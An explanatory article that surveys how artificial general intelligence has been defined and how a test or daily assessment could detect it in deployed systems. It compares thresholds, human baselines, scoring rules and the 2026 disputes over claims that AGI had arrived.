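# Defining and detecting AGI in deployed AI systems: thresholds, tests and daily assessment

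## What a test for AGI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and level of ability of a human being. Precise definitions differ, and no test for it is generally accepted. Company leaders nevertheless speak of AGI as a line that a system crosses at a particular time. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then stated that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a nonprofit that promotes AGI research, notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Without these, outsiders cannot check the claims.

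### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud wrote at the University of Maryland for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". He meant AI systems that equal or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in jobs as different as running a mine and planning a battle, but they did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud was writing about arms races, and he cared about replacing people because they slow military operations down when they tire, make mistakes or refuse to act.

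The phrase reached AI research separately, through a book on broadly capable AI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates this to about 2002 and says he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the date as 2001.

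Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term AGI appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, where the computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else.

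The meaning of AGI has changed over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could grease a car as well as read Shakespeare. Robots stayed clumsy, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions then dropped physical tasks, until AGI meant roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term a "constantly moving goalpost". Test designers have to account for this, because a system might pass under the computer-based definition and fail under Gubrud's, which includes running a mine.

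By late 2026, President Trump had ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had started using the new term on their companies' earnings calls, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that substantially exceeds human ability across a broad range of activities, a higher threshold than AGI.

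### Why people want to know

How AGI is defined can have financial and legal consequences. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold for AGI at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents that the news outlet The Information described and Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* recounts. Some government policies refer to AGI, and Mitchell told Scientific American that different definitions could change how officials apply them. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought it impossible to write one regulation that fits every definition. More generally, Burnell and colleagues worry that without agreed measurement, people both overrate and underrate existing systems, and policymakers cannot plan.

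These users would not all want the same detector. A party to a contract needs a threshold that a court can apply, and can probably accept a late answer. A government that shares Gubrud's fears would rather be warned early, even if some warnings turn out to be wrong.

### Systems, abilities and scores

A model is the trained network by itself. Users almost always interact with a deployed system, which combines a model with its instructions, tools, memory, safeguards and computing budget. The software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its actions and decides what it keeps between steps is called the harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and a model without its tools would not perform as the product does. Two products built on the same model can therefore receive different verdicts, and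 a verdict may no longer hold after the developer changes any part of the product.

An ability is what a system can do dependably over a whole class of tasks, as distinct from its performance on one occasion. The two can differ widely in current AI systems because these have randomness built in. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeating the same task can produce wildly different results, especially when it has many steps. One brilliant answer shows only that the system can sometimes produce such an answer, and one failure tells us even less about its ability.

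A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A threshold is the value or condition at which someone declares that a system has the ability being tested. Benchmarks don't include thresholds, so a person has to choose one. For example, the DeepMind paper divides cognition into ten faculties and places a system on the distribution of human results for each. The threshold could be a result above the human median in all ten faculties, or the 99th percentile in all ten, and many imaginable systems would meet the first but not the second. The paper also considers requiring the best human score in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

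Public arguments tend to skip this choice. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, that he had completed with the company's model Claude. Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no machine could yet drive a car everywhere a person can. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that neither superintelligence nor AGI has a universally agreed threshold. Without one, neither the proof nor the limits of self-driving cars can settle the dispute.

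### From a definition to someone who acts

A working detector needs seven things: a definition, tasks that represent it, a human baseline, a system under test, a score, a decision rule, and someone who acts on the result. An invented example shows how they connect. A town council hires temporary office workers and wants to know when a commercial AI assistant called Clerk could do any job the council gives those workers.

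The council starts by defining Clerk as general if it can do any desk job that an ordinary adult can learn in a day. This is a far lower bar than AGI, but the definition has the same form, and it already excludes abilities that someone else might have included, such as lifting boxes or calming an angry visitor at the counter.

Nobody can test a system on every desk job, so the council writes 100 tasks to represent them, such as reconciling invoices, rearranging a week of meetings and applying an unfamiliar set of filing rules. Burnell and colleagues ask that such tasks be kept private to prevent contamination, which occurs when a system has been exposed to the answers before the test. They also want an independent party to check the tasks and results, and the tasks to vary in difficulty and format, because the quirks of a format can by themselves raise or lower a score.

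The next part of the test is the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The council recruits 200 adults and gives them the instructions, time and tools that Clerk will have. Their median score is 80 tasks out of 100. The baseline depends on who is tested. If the council had tested only its most experienced staff, the median might have been 95, and Clerk would face a higher threshold under the same definition. The DeepMind paper proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

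The test must define the system just as specifically. The council records that it is testing Clerk as its staff would receive it on 1 March, with web search and memory switched on and ten minutes for each task. Clerk completes 83 tasks, so its score is 83.

The decision rule determines what a score of 83 means. The council has decided in advance to declare a crossing only when Clerk scores above 80 on three days running, so nothing happens on 1 March. If the scores stay above 80 through 3 March, the personnel manager gets a message. She has authority to pause new temporary contracts and order a review. The council needs someone with this kind of authority for the measurement to have any effect.

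Real tests usually have only some of these parts. The DeepMind protocol describes tasks, baselines and scores in detail and produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but it sets no threshold for declaring AGI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an informal test. It defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. The writer gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 several hard tasks, including turning a small USB keyboard into a games console and starting a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. He concluded that the model is "almost" AGI, held back by a jagged profile, meaning that it is very strong in some abilities and weak in others. The post has a definition, tasks, a system and a verdict, but its human baseline and score rest largely on the writer's own impression, so a second tester using the same definition could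 reasonably reach a different verdict.

### How a detector goes wrong

A false alarm is a declaration that a system has crossed the threshold when it has not. A missed crossing occurs when a system has the ability but the detector raises no alarm. If the alarm comes late, the detection delay is the time between the crossing and the alarm.

Rules that give fewer false alarms usually take longer to detect a real change. In the council's case, suppose Clerk is slightly below the line, with a long-run average of 78, and scores above 80 by luck on one day in five. A rule that requires only one day above 80 will give a false alarm after five days on average. If each day succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average wait for *r* successes in a row is (1 − *p*^*r*) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*r*) days. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 3, the three-day rule will therefore give a false alarm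 after 155 days on average. Now suppose an update raises Clerk's true average to 82, so that it scores above 80 on seven days in ten. The single-day rule would detect this after 1.4 days on average, and the three-day rule after 6.4. Whether the extra five days are acceptable depends on what the personnel manager does when the message arrives.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If 90 of the council's 100 tasks involve standard forms, and Clerk has had long practice on such forms, then its score of 83 mostly reflects its skill with forms and is weak evidence that it can learn a new desk job in a day. Running the same test for a year would make the score more precise but would not fix this problem. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine's good mark on the bar exam, or on another test written for people, does not show that it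 can do what a person with the same mark could do. With a person, examiners can assume a good deal about the abilities behind the answers.

### What daily assessment would mean

Assessing systems daily means keeping the definition, the threshold and the human baseline fixed, running the tasks every day on named deployed systems, and applying the decision rule to each new score. Change detection, by contrast, tests whether a system behaves differently from before, without measuring how capable it is. It therefore can't show whether a system meets the threshold, because an assistant can change overnight and remain far below it, or already be above it without changing.

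The public daily trackers found so far detect changes in performance, mainly declines. AI Stupid Level, a site that sells a service that sends each request to the model that currently tests best, has run fixed tasks on commercial models since August 2025 and compares each model with its own past results. A tracker of the coding tool Claude Code runs daily to catch statistically significant drops in performance, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Both are useful to customers who fear that a product has quietly got worse, but neither is designed to detect AGI.

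We have so far found no public project that runs a daily AGI test on a named deployed system, and no proposal for one. The closest is AGI.CLOCK, an anonymous web page that fetches published scores on six benchmarks every day and compares the best AI score on each with a figure for expert humans. It defines AGI as surpassing the human figure on all six at once, and on 13 June 2026 it showed this threshold as reached.

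The page has a definition, tasks, baselines, scores and a rule, but it doesn't test a particular system. The best score on each benchmark may belong to a different system, so the alarm can go off when no single system has passed all six. The human baselines also vary widely, from 92% on a set of software repairs to 5% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, where the AI score is 47.6%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the AI and human scores were both 85%. The page's rule requires "surpassing" the human score, so the alarm should not have gone off. The page fetches scores every day, but this isn't daily testing because the scores change only when somebody publishes a new result.

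## Definitions of AGI and the threshold each one sets

The same scores could lead to a different verdict under a definition other than AGI.CLOCK's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against five families of definition, using the same evidence from 2024 and 2025 for each. Only the definitions based purely on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, human psychology and the ability to learn new skills did not. The economic definitions gave no answer because they would have needed evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another reader might place some of them differently.

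To identify the threshold a definition sets, it helps to ask what it measures, which people it compares a system with, and what evidence would show whether a system meets the definition.

### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on two separate scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Deep Blue, for example, played chess better than almost anyone but could do nothing else. ChatGPT in 2023 would attempt almost any task that involved words, and did most of them to a modest standard.

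An AI system at the lowest level, Emerging, performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so testers would compare a system's English prose only with that of people literate and fluent in English. A system counts as a general AI at a given level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks.

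Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches what most people had meant by AGI. They placed the chatbots of September 2023 one level lower, at Emerging AGI, because the chatbots were competent at writing short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks, including mathematics.

The comparison group makes Competent AGI harder to reach than it sounds. Half of all translators are at least as good as the median translator, but a Competent AGI would have to reach the median of the practitioners in most fields at once, which hardly anybody does.

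The scheme does not require physical tasks, although being able to do them makes a system more general. It rates a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since legal, ethical or social obstacles might keep a capable system out of use. Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from ability because people choose how much autonomy to give a system. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but the owner of an Expert AGI may have good reasons to use it only as a tool, which would not change its ability level.

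Showing that a system is not AGI at some level is easier than showing that it is, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists several, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while somebody tries to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. These examples are the right kind of evidence, though they may be out of date, since Todd was writing when GPT-5.4 was current.

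To classify a system as AGI, testers would need a broad and growing set of tasks, and the system would have to pass most of them. Morris and colleagues did not build this benchmark, and they declined to say what share of the tasks would be enough. They expect it to be very high but probably less than 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. It is therefore unclear whether a system that passed 80% of the tasks would qualify. Todd accepts that any cut-off for generality is ultimately arbitrary, but he defends the human level as the natural choice. He argues that an AI with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool, while one that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce.

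### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* sets the threshold for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its measurement of this on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many mental tests and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some degree.

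The definition takes ten broad abilities from this theory and gives each a maximum of ten points. The total is the AGI Score, and 100% means AGI. These are the two scores that the paper reports:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
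| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each row's score adds up several smaller scores. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned two points for deduction, two out of four for induction, two for understanding what other people believe and one for planning. It earned none for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together accounted for 29 of its 57 points.

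Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and keep it. Four of its ten points are for forming associations, such as remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday. Three are for retaining the gist of stories and events, and three are for exact recall, such as repeating a shopping list from an earlier conversation. Neither model earned any of the ten points. Users can easily miss this gap because developers compensate with long context windows, which let a model work with a lot of text at once. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". They are expensive, and they stop working when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

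On 19 August 2026, the project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for a model released that year. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it act as an agent, would beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but he doubted that it would get full marks in every area. Anyone can grade a newer system by hand using the best tests available at the time, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset. This keeps the definition from depending on outdated benchmarks, but *A Definition of AGI* accepts that two graders can give the same system different scores.

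The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the score's human reference group sound clearer than it is. The points don't come from a measured group of people. A score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, which the paper distinguishes from merely having a college degree. Most graduates would presumably lose points somewhere, which would put the 100% threshold above the typical educated adult.

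A more basic objection is that the theory describes people. Someone who does well in one broad ability usually does well in the others, which is partly why psychologists speak of general intelligence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts the theory as a way of choosing varied test content, but points out that this use does not establish that abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people. The pattern has also changed among AI systems. On a set of four benchmarks, the single combined score that best separated the systems of 2023 and 2024 captured 92% of the variation between them. The figure was 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. This makes it harder to treat the total as a measure of one underlying quantity, but it hardly affects the ten separate scores, which would mean the same if the abilities were unrelated.

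### A profile in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues do not give a total score. Their framework also has ten parts, but they are not all the same as the AGI Score's. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave out speed, which makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and would report it separately.

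They criticise earlier proposals, including *A Definition of AGI*, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. They instead propose ranking the system on each cognitive faculty against a representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education.

The 50th percentile is therefore a different threshold here than in the Levels of AGI. If the task is to summarise a Portuguese newspaper article, the Levels of AGI would compare the system with people who read Portuguese. Most people in a representative sample of British adults can't read Portuguese, so a system could score above the median with a poor summary.

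Being above the median in all ten faculties is a stricter condition than being as able as a typical person. At most half of the human sample could meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, each person would have a one-in-two chance of being above the median on each, and only one person in 2^10, or 1,024, would meet the condition. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the true share lies between these extremes.

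Burnell and colleagues' framework rules out AGI for any system that lags behind humans in even one of ten faculties, since, they write, such a system clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. The framework has no rule for confirming that a system is AGI. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

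When the framework came out in March 2026, good tests were missing for about half of it, so nobody could have filled in a complete profile. Burnell and colleagues wrote in their announcement that the largest gaps were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of these five. According to the framework, researchers have also yet to establish how much a weakness in each faculty matters for practical work.

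### A system without long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* considers a system with an AGI Score of 90% and a score of zero for long-term memory storage. The simplest such system has full marks in the other nine abilities. Suppose full marks put it above both the median person and the median skilled person in those nine. Whether it is AGI then depends on how the rule combines the ten results.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
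|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten must be 100% | 90% | Not AGI |
| Average of the ten must be at least 90% | 90% | AGI |
| Lowest of the ten must be at least 90% | 0% | Not AGI |
| Above the median adult in every ability | Fails on memory | Not AGI |
| At or above the median skilled adult in most abilities | Passes in nine of ten | AGI, if no ability is compulsory |

A second system that scores 90% in every ability would also average 90%, although it remembers nearly everything and the first forgets each conversation when it ends. Their lowest scores show the difference.

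*A Definition of AGI* sets its threshold at 100%. Each of the ten abilities contributes at most ten points, so a system reaches 100% only with full marks on every ability, and checking the average gives the same result as checking the lowest score. The average can mislead when the threshold is lower or when someone reads a score of 57% as more than halfway to AGI. With a threshold of 95%, for example, a system could pass while lacking half of one ability. A working detector would probably still need a threshold below 100%, because a single faulty question could otherwise keep a system from ever passing.

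Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average for this reason. It allows strength in one ability to make up for weakness in another, whereas in people reasoning depends on working memory, and lasting knowledge depends on long-term storage. He proposes a family of averages that can be made more or less forgiving. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is

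((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. At *p* = 0 the formula is replaced by the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For the system without memory, *p* = 1 gives 90%, *p* = ½ gives 0.9², or 81%, and any *p* of zero or below gives zero.

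Fourati considers the lowest score too harsh to be practical, because it stays the same however much the other nine abilities improve. He therefore averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. Under this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point higher than the paper's total of 57%. The system without memory would get about 36%.

Fourati's criticism of the average is convincing, but his replacement also depends on choices, such as running *p* from −1 to 1, which psychology gives no reason to do. To support the replacement, he notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its result on another hard benchmark. These percentages are on unrelated scales, so two near matches are weak evidence.

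His paper also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the model's score of zero for memory should make the mean zero. He avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. If he had used one billionth, the result would have been about 8%.

The same problem occurs within each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19% when Fourati combines its subscores with a weighted geometric mean, because it scored zero for adaptation. Cognitive profiles can have this problem too. Burnell and colleagues note that the simplest way to get one memory score is to aggregate the results of several memory tasks. A system could then score above the human median for memory while always forgetting to do things it had planned to do later.

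Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage gets nine points from those two abilities. A system that scores 90% for knowledge and zero for speed also gets nine. Reynolds argues that these failures are not equivalent, because a system that cannot retain anything new lacks a component of general intelligence, while a slow system does not.

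Replacing the average with the minimum doesn't solve this problem, because a system would fail for being slow just as it would for having no memory. A deaf adult would also fail because of a very low score on auditory processing, despite clearly having general intelligence. A better rule would require certain abilities and allow weakness in some of the others. Morris and colleagues come close to this by calling the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, which would count against the system without memory. But they leave open whether a system must always pass tests of this ability to earn a level.

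*A Definition of AGI*, which proposes the AGI Score, anticipates much of this criticism. It compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, describes its weights as one of many possible sets, and warns that the total could mislead. It recommends publishing the ten scores alongside the total. Fourati's disagreement with the paper is therefore about the headline number, and hardly at all about what GPT-5 could and couldn't do.

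### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on work rather than mental abilities. It also requires autonomy instead of grading it separately, so an Exceptional AGI that its owner used only as a tool might not qualify.

The charter doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by the researchers, treats the definition as close to doing most jobs as well as a typical person. Morris and colleagues place it at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The charter's wording allows both readings, so a system could far exceed the first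 threshold while still falling far short of the second.

"Most" is just as ambiguous. Suppose AI outperforms people in 60 of an economy's 100 occupations, but those 60 employ only 30% of the workforce. Whether AI outperforms people at "most" work then depends on whether we count occupations or workers. It is also unclear whether physical jobs count. Morris and colleagues infer that they probably don't, since OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021.

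An advantage of the definition is that economists already measure work. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value, although they may count indirectly when they produce books or good managers. They also object that the definition seems to require deployment. A system might be able to do a job but never be used for it, because of the law or because customers prefer a person.

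Todd's test for AGI is whether, for almost any job, an employer would rather hire an AI than a human. In early 2026, he thought the answer was clearly no. Hiring decisions are good evidence because employers back them with money, but they can lag behind the capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment in products and its effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the delay for AI may be much shorter. Even so, a government that waited for AGI to appear in employment statistics would detect it long after it arrived. It could get an earlier answer by testing systems on samples of real work, but it would then have to assume that economic effects will follow from task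 performance.

The reported Microsoft agreement sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits. That is easier to check than the charter's definition, but further from what most people mean by general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* objects that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, according to Aguilera Briones. Chollet rejects performance as the thing to measure.

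Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game until each wins half its games against club players, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. They rank equally under a definition based on performance, but the first ranks far higher under Chollet's. The difference matters outside games too, because a system that needs millions of examples can only learn jobs for which millions of examples exist.

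Efficiency is a matter of degree, so this definition needs an added threshold before anyone can use it to decide whether a system is AGI. An obvious threshold would be learning a wide range of new tasks from no more experience than an ordinary person needs. The people used as the baseline would then have to be beginners, since the comparison is between learners, and testers would have to record how much practice each person and system used.

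Practice is easy to count during a test but not during training. A system that seems to learn a game in 20 rounds may have trained on hundreds of similar games before its release, and outsiders usually can't find out. ARC-AGI is meant to avoid this problem by using abstract puzzles that people solve easily and that systems should not have seen.

In 2025, the best competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By June 2026, the best ARC-AGI-2 score on AGI.CLOCK was 85%, and the series had moved on to ARC-AGI-3. The rise in the score alone doesn't show whether systems became much better at learning or developers became better at preparing them for this kind of puzzle. If preparation explains most of the rise, the puzzles no longer work as a test, but Chollet's definition still holds.

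Other definitions have adopted part of Chollet's idea. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, and Burnell and colleagues include it among their ten faculties. Both schemes require a system to be good at a range of tasks already, as well as to learn well. Under Chollet's definition, a system that knew very little but learned very fast could count as highly intelligent.

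### Definitions that forecasters use

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how forecasters define it. Surveys of experts often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", but the definition of that term varies. Sarma and colleagues trace one version to a 2016 survey, which defined it as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Aguilera Briones describes a later survey of AI researchers that used the same term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much higher threshold.

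In that later survey, from 2023, the median estimate for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. The two estimates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply would seem to make full automation possible. The time employers would need to adopt the machines may explain part of the gap. The wording probably contributes too, because Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

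The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a higher threshold with "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could reach the level of the median skilled adult in every field, which would make it a Competent AGI, and still be far below this threshold.

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and are scored for accuracy, needs stricter evidence than a survey because someone must eventually rule on whether each event has happened. Each question therefore has concrete criteria that an outsider can verify. The site has separate criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI, some of which include robotics. Sarma and colleagues judge that these set a lower bar than many common definitions, because criteria must be narrow to be checkable, and narrow criteria are easier to meet. The site's median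 forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This forecast is not directly comparable with the survey's 2047, since a system could meet the Metaculus criteria without being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

A question can also leave out AGI and ask about a particular achievement or effect. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a long-term panel of AI experts, has asked whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%, so a definite target did not bring their forecasts much closer together. The result might also be disputed. If a mathematician solves one of these problems with the help of an AI system, someone will have to decide whether AI solved it or helped a person solve it.

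## Why the boundary stays disputed, and who draws it

There was also no agreement in September 2026 on who decides whether a system is AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about that time, perhaps to that model. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he gave particular weight to Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than people can. Within days, Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived.

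OpenAI itself made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard noted, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Brockman had cited the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that although Astra was meaningful progress, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

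Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that no definition or measurement was stable enough to support the claim.

Brockman and Huang named no threshold. Walsh's remark implies that AGI must match all human cognitive abilities, so a single ordinary failure would show that Astra falls short. That failure would hardly matter under "Levels of AGI," which requires a system to handle only most cognitive tasks. Walsh and Huang could therefore agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

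Perhaps nobody can name the right threshold because no sharp boundary exists. People give four reasons for this view: ability is continuous, it has many dimensions, the term "human-level" is incomplete, and the word "AGI" carries a value judgment.

### Ability is continuous

Suppose the town council's office assistant, Clerk, can do 40 of the 100 test tasks, and everyone agrees it is not a general office worker. Learning one more task surely wouldn't make it one. The same seems true at 41 and 42, and repeating the step leads to the absurd conclusion that Clerk would not qualify even at 100. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap.

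The argument shows that any exact cut-off is a convention, but not that all verdicts are equally good. Three grains are not a heap, and a million are. Likewise, Deep Blue was not AGI under any of the main definitions, and a system that outdid every person at every task would satisfy nearly all of them.

Law depends on lines of this kind. Many countries let people vote at 18 because officials need a rule they can check, even though people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve at that age. A legislature could defend 17 or 19 almost as well, but not 3 or 60. It also sets the age before it knows how any particular person would vote. A threshold for AGI can work the same way if someone publishes it before the test.

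OpenAI's internal safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Business Standard describes as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems, largely without help. Hacking skill is continuous, like other skills, but OpenAI still judged that Astra had crossed the threshold and restricted its most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. The OpenAI president's remark about AGI came with no written threshold and no comparable decision.

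Under a conventional threshold of 80, systems that score 79 and 81 get opposite verdicts although they are nearly equal. The council could reduce this problem by reporting "no" below 75, "yes" above 85 and "borderline" in between. The edges of the band are conventions too, but crossing one matters less, since a move from "no" to "borderline" might only prompt a closer look.

### Abilities do not line up

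Another objection is that there is no single scale on which to set a cut-off. If one system is better at mathematics and another at remembering conversations, neither is more able overall until someone decides how much each ability counts. One system is also unlikely to be better at everything when many abilities are compared. If two systems' scores on ten abilities were independent and never tied, one system would beat the other on all ten in only 2 × (1/2)^10 of cases, or one in 512.

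Real systems are often easier to rank than this because their abilities tend to improve together. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten parts of the AGI Score, so we can rank them without choosing weights. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are harder to rank. OpenAI measured gains in many areas, but Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents.

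Even so, a test can set a threshold without ranking systems. A driving examiner can require a pass in both the theory and road tests without deciding whether a careful driver who forgets signs is better than a careless one who knows them all. A test for AGI could similarly set a minimum for each ability, so that every system either passes or fails.

The objection does show that "more intelligent" doesn't always have a definite meaning. Someone still has to choose which abilities are required and how much of each is enough. For a jagged system, such as the one without long-term memory, that choice can decide whether it counts as AGI.

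### "Human-level" at what, and compared with whom

OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In response, Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. Aguilera Briones similarly says that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves the people, the tasks, and the conditions of access and effort unspecified.

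The time limit given to human test-takers can alone change whether a system counts as reaching human level. The council gave its 200 adults ten minutes for each task, and their median score was 80. With an hour for each task, their median might have been 95. Clerk's score of 83 is above the first median but well below the second.

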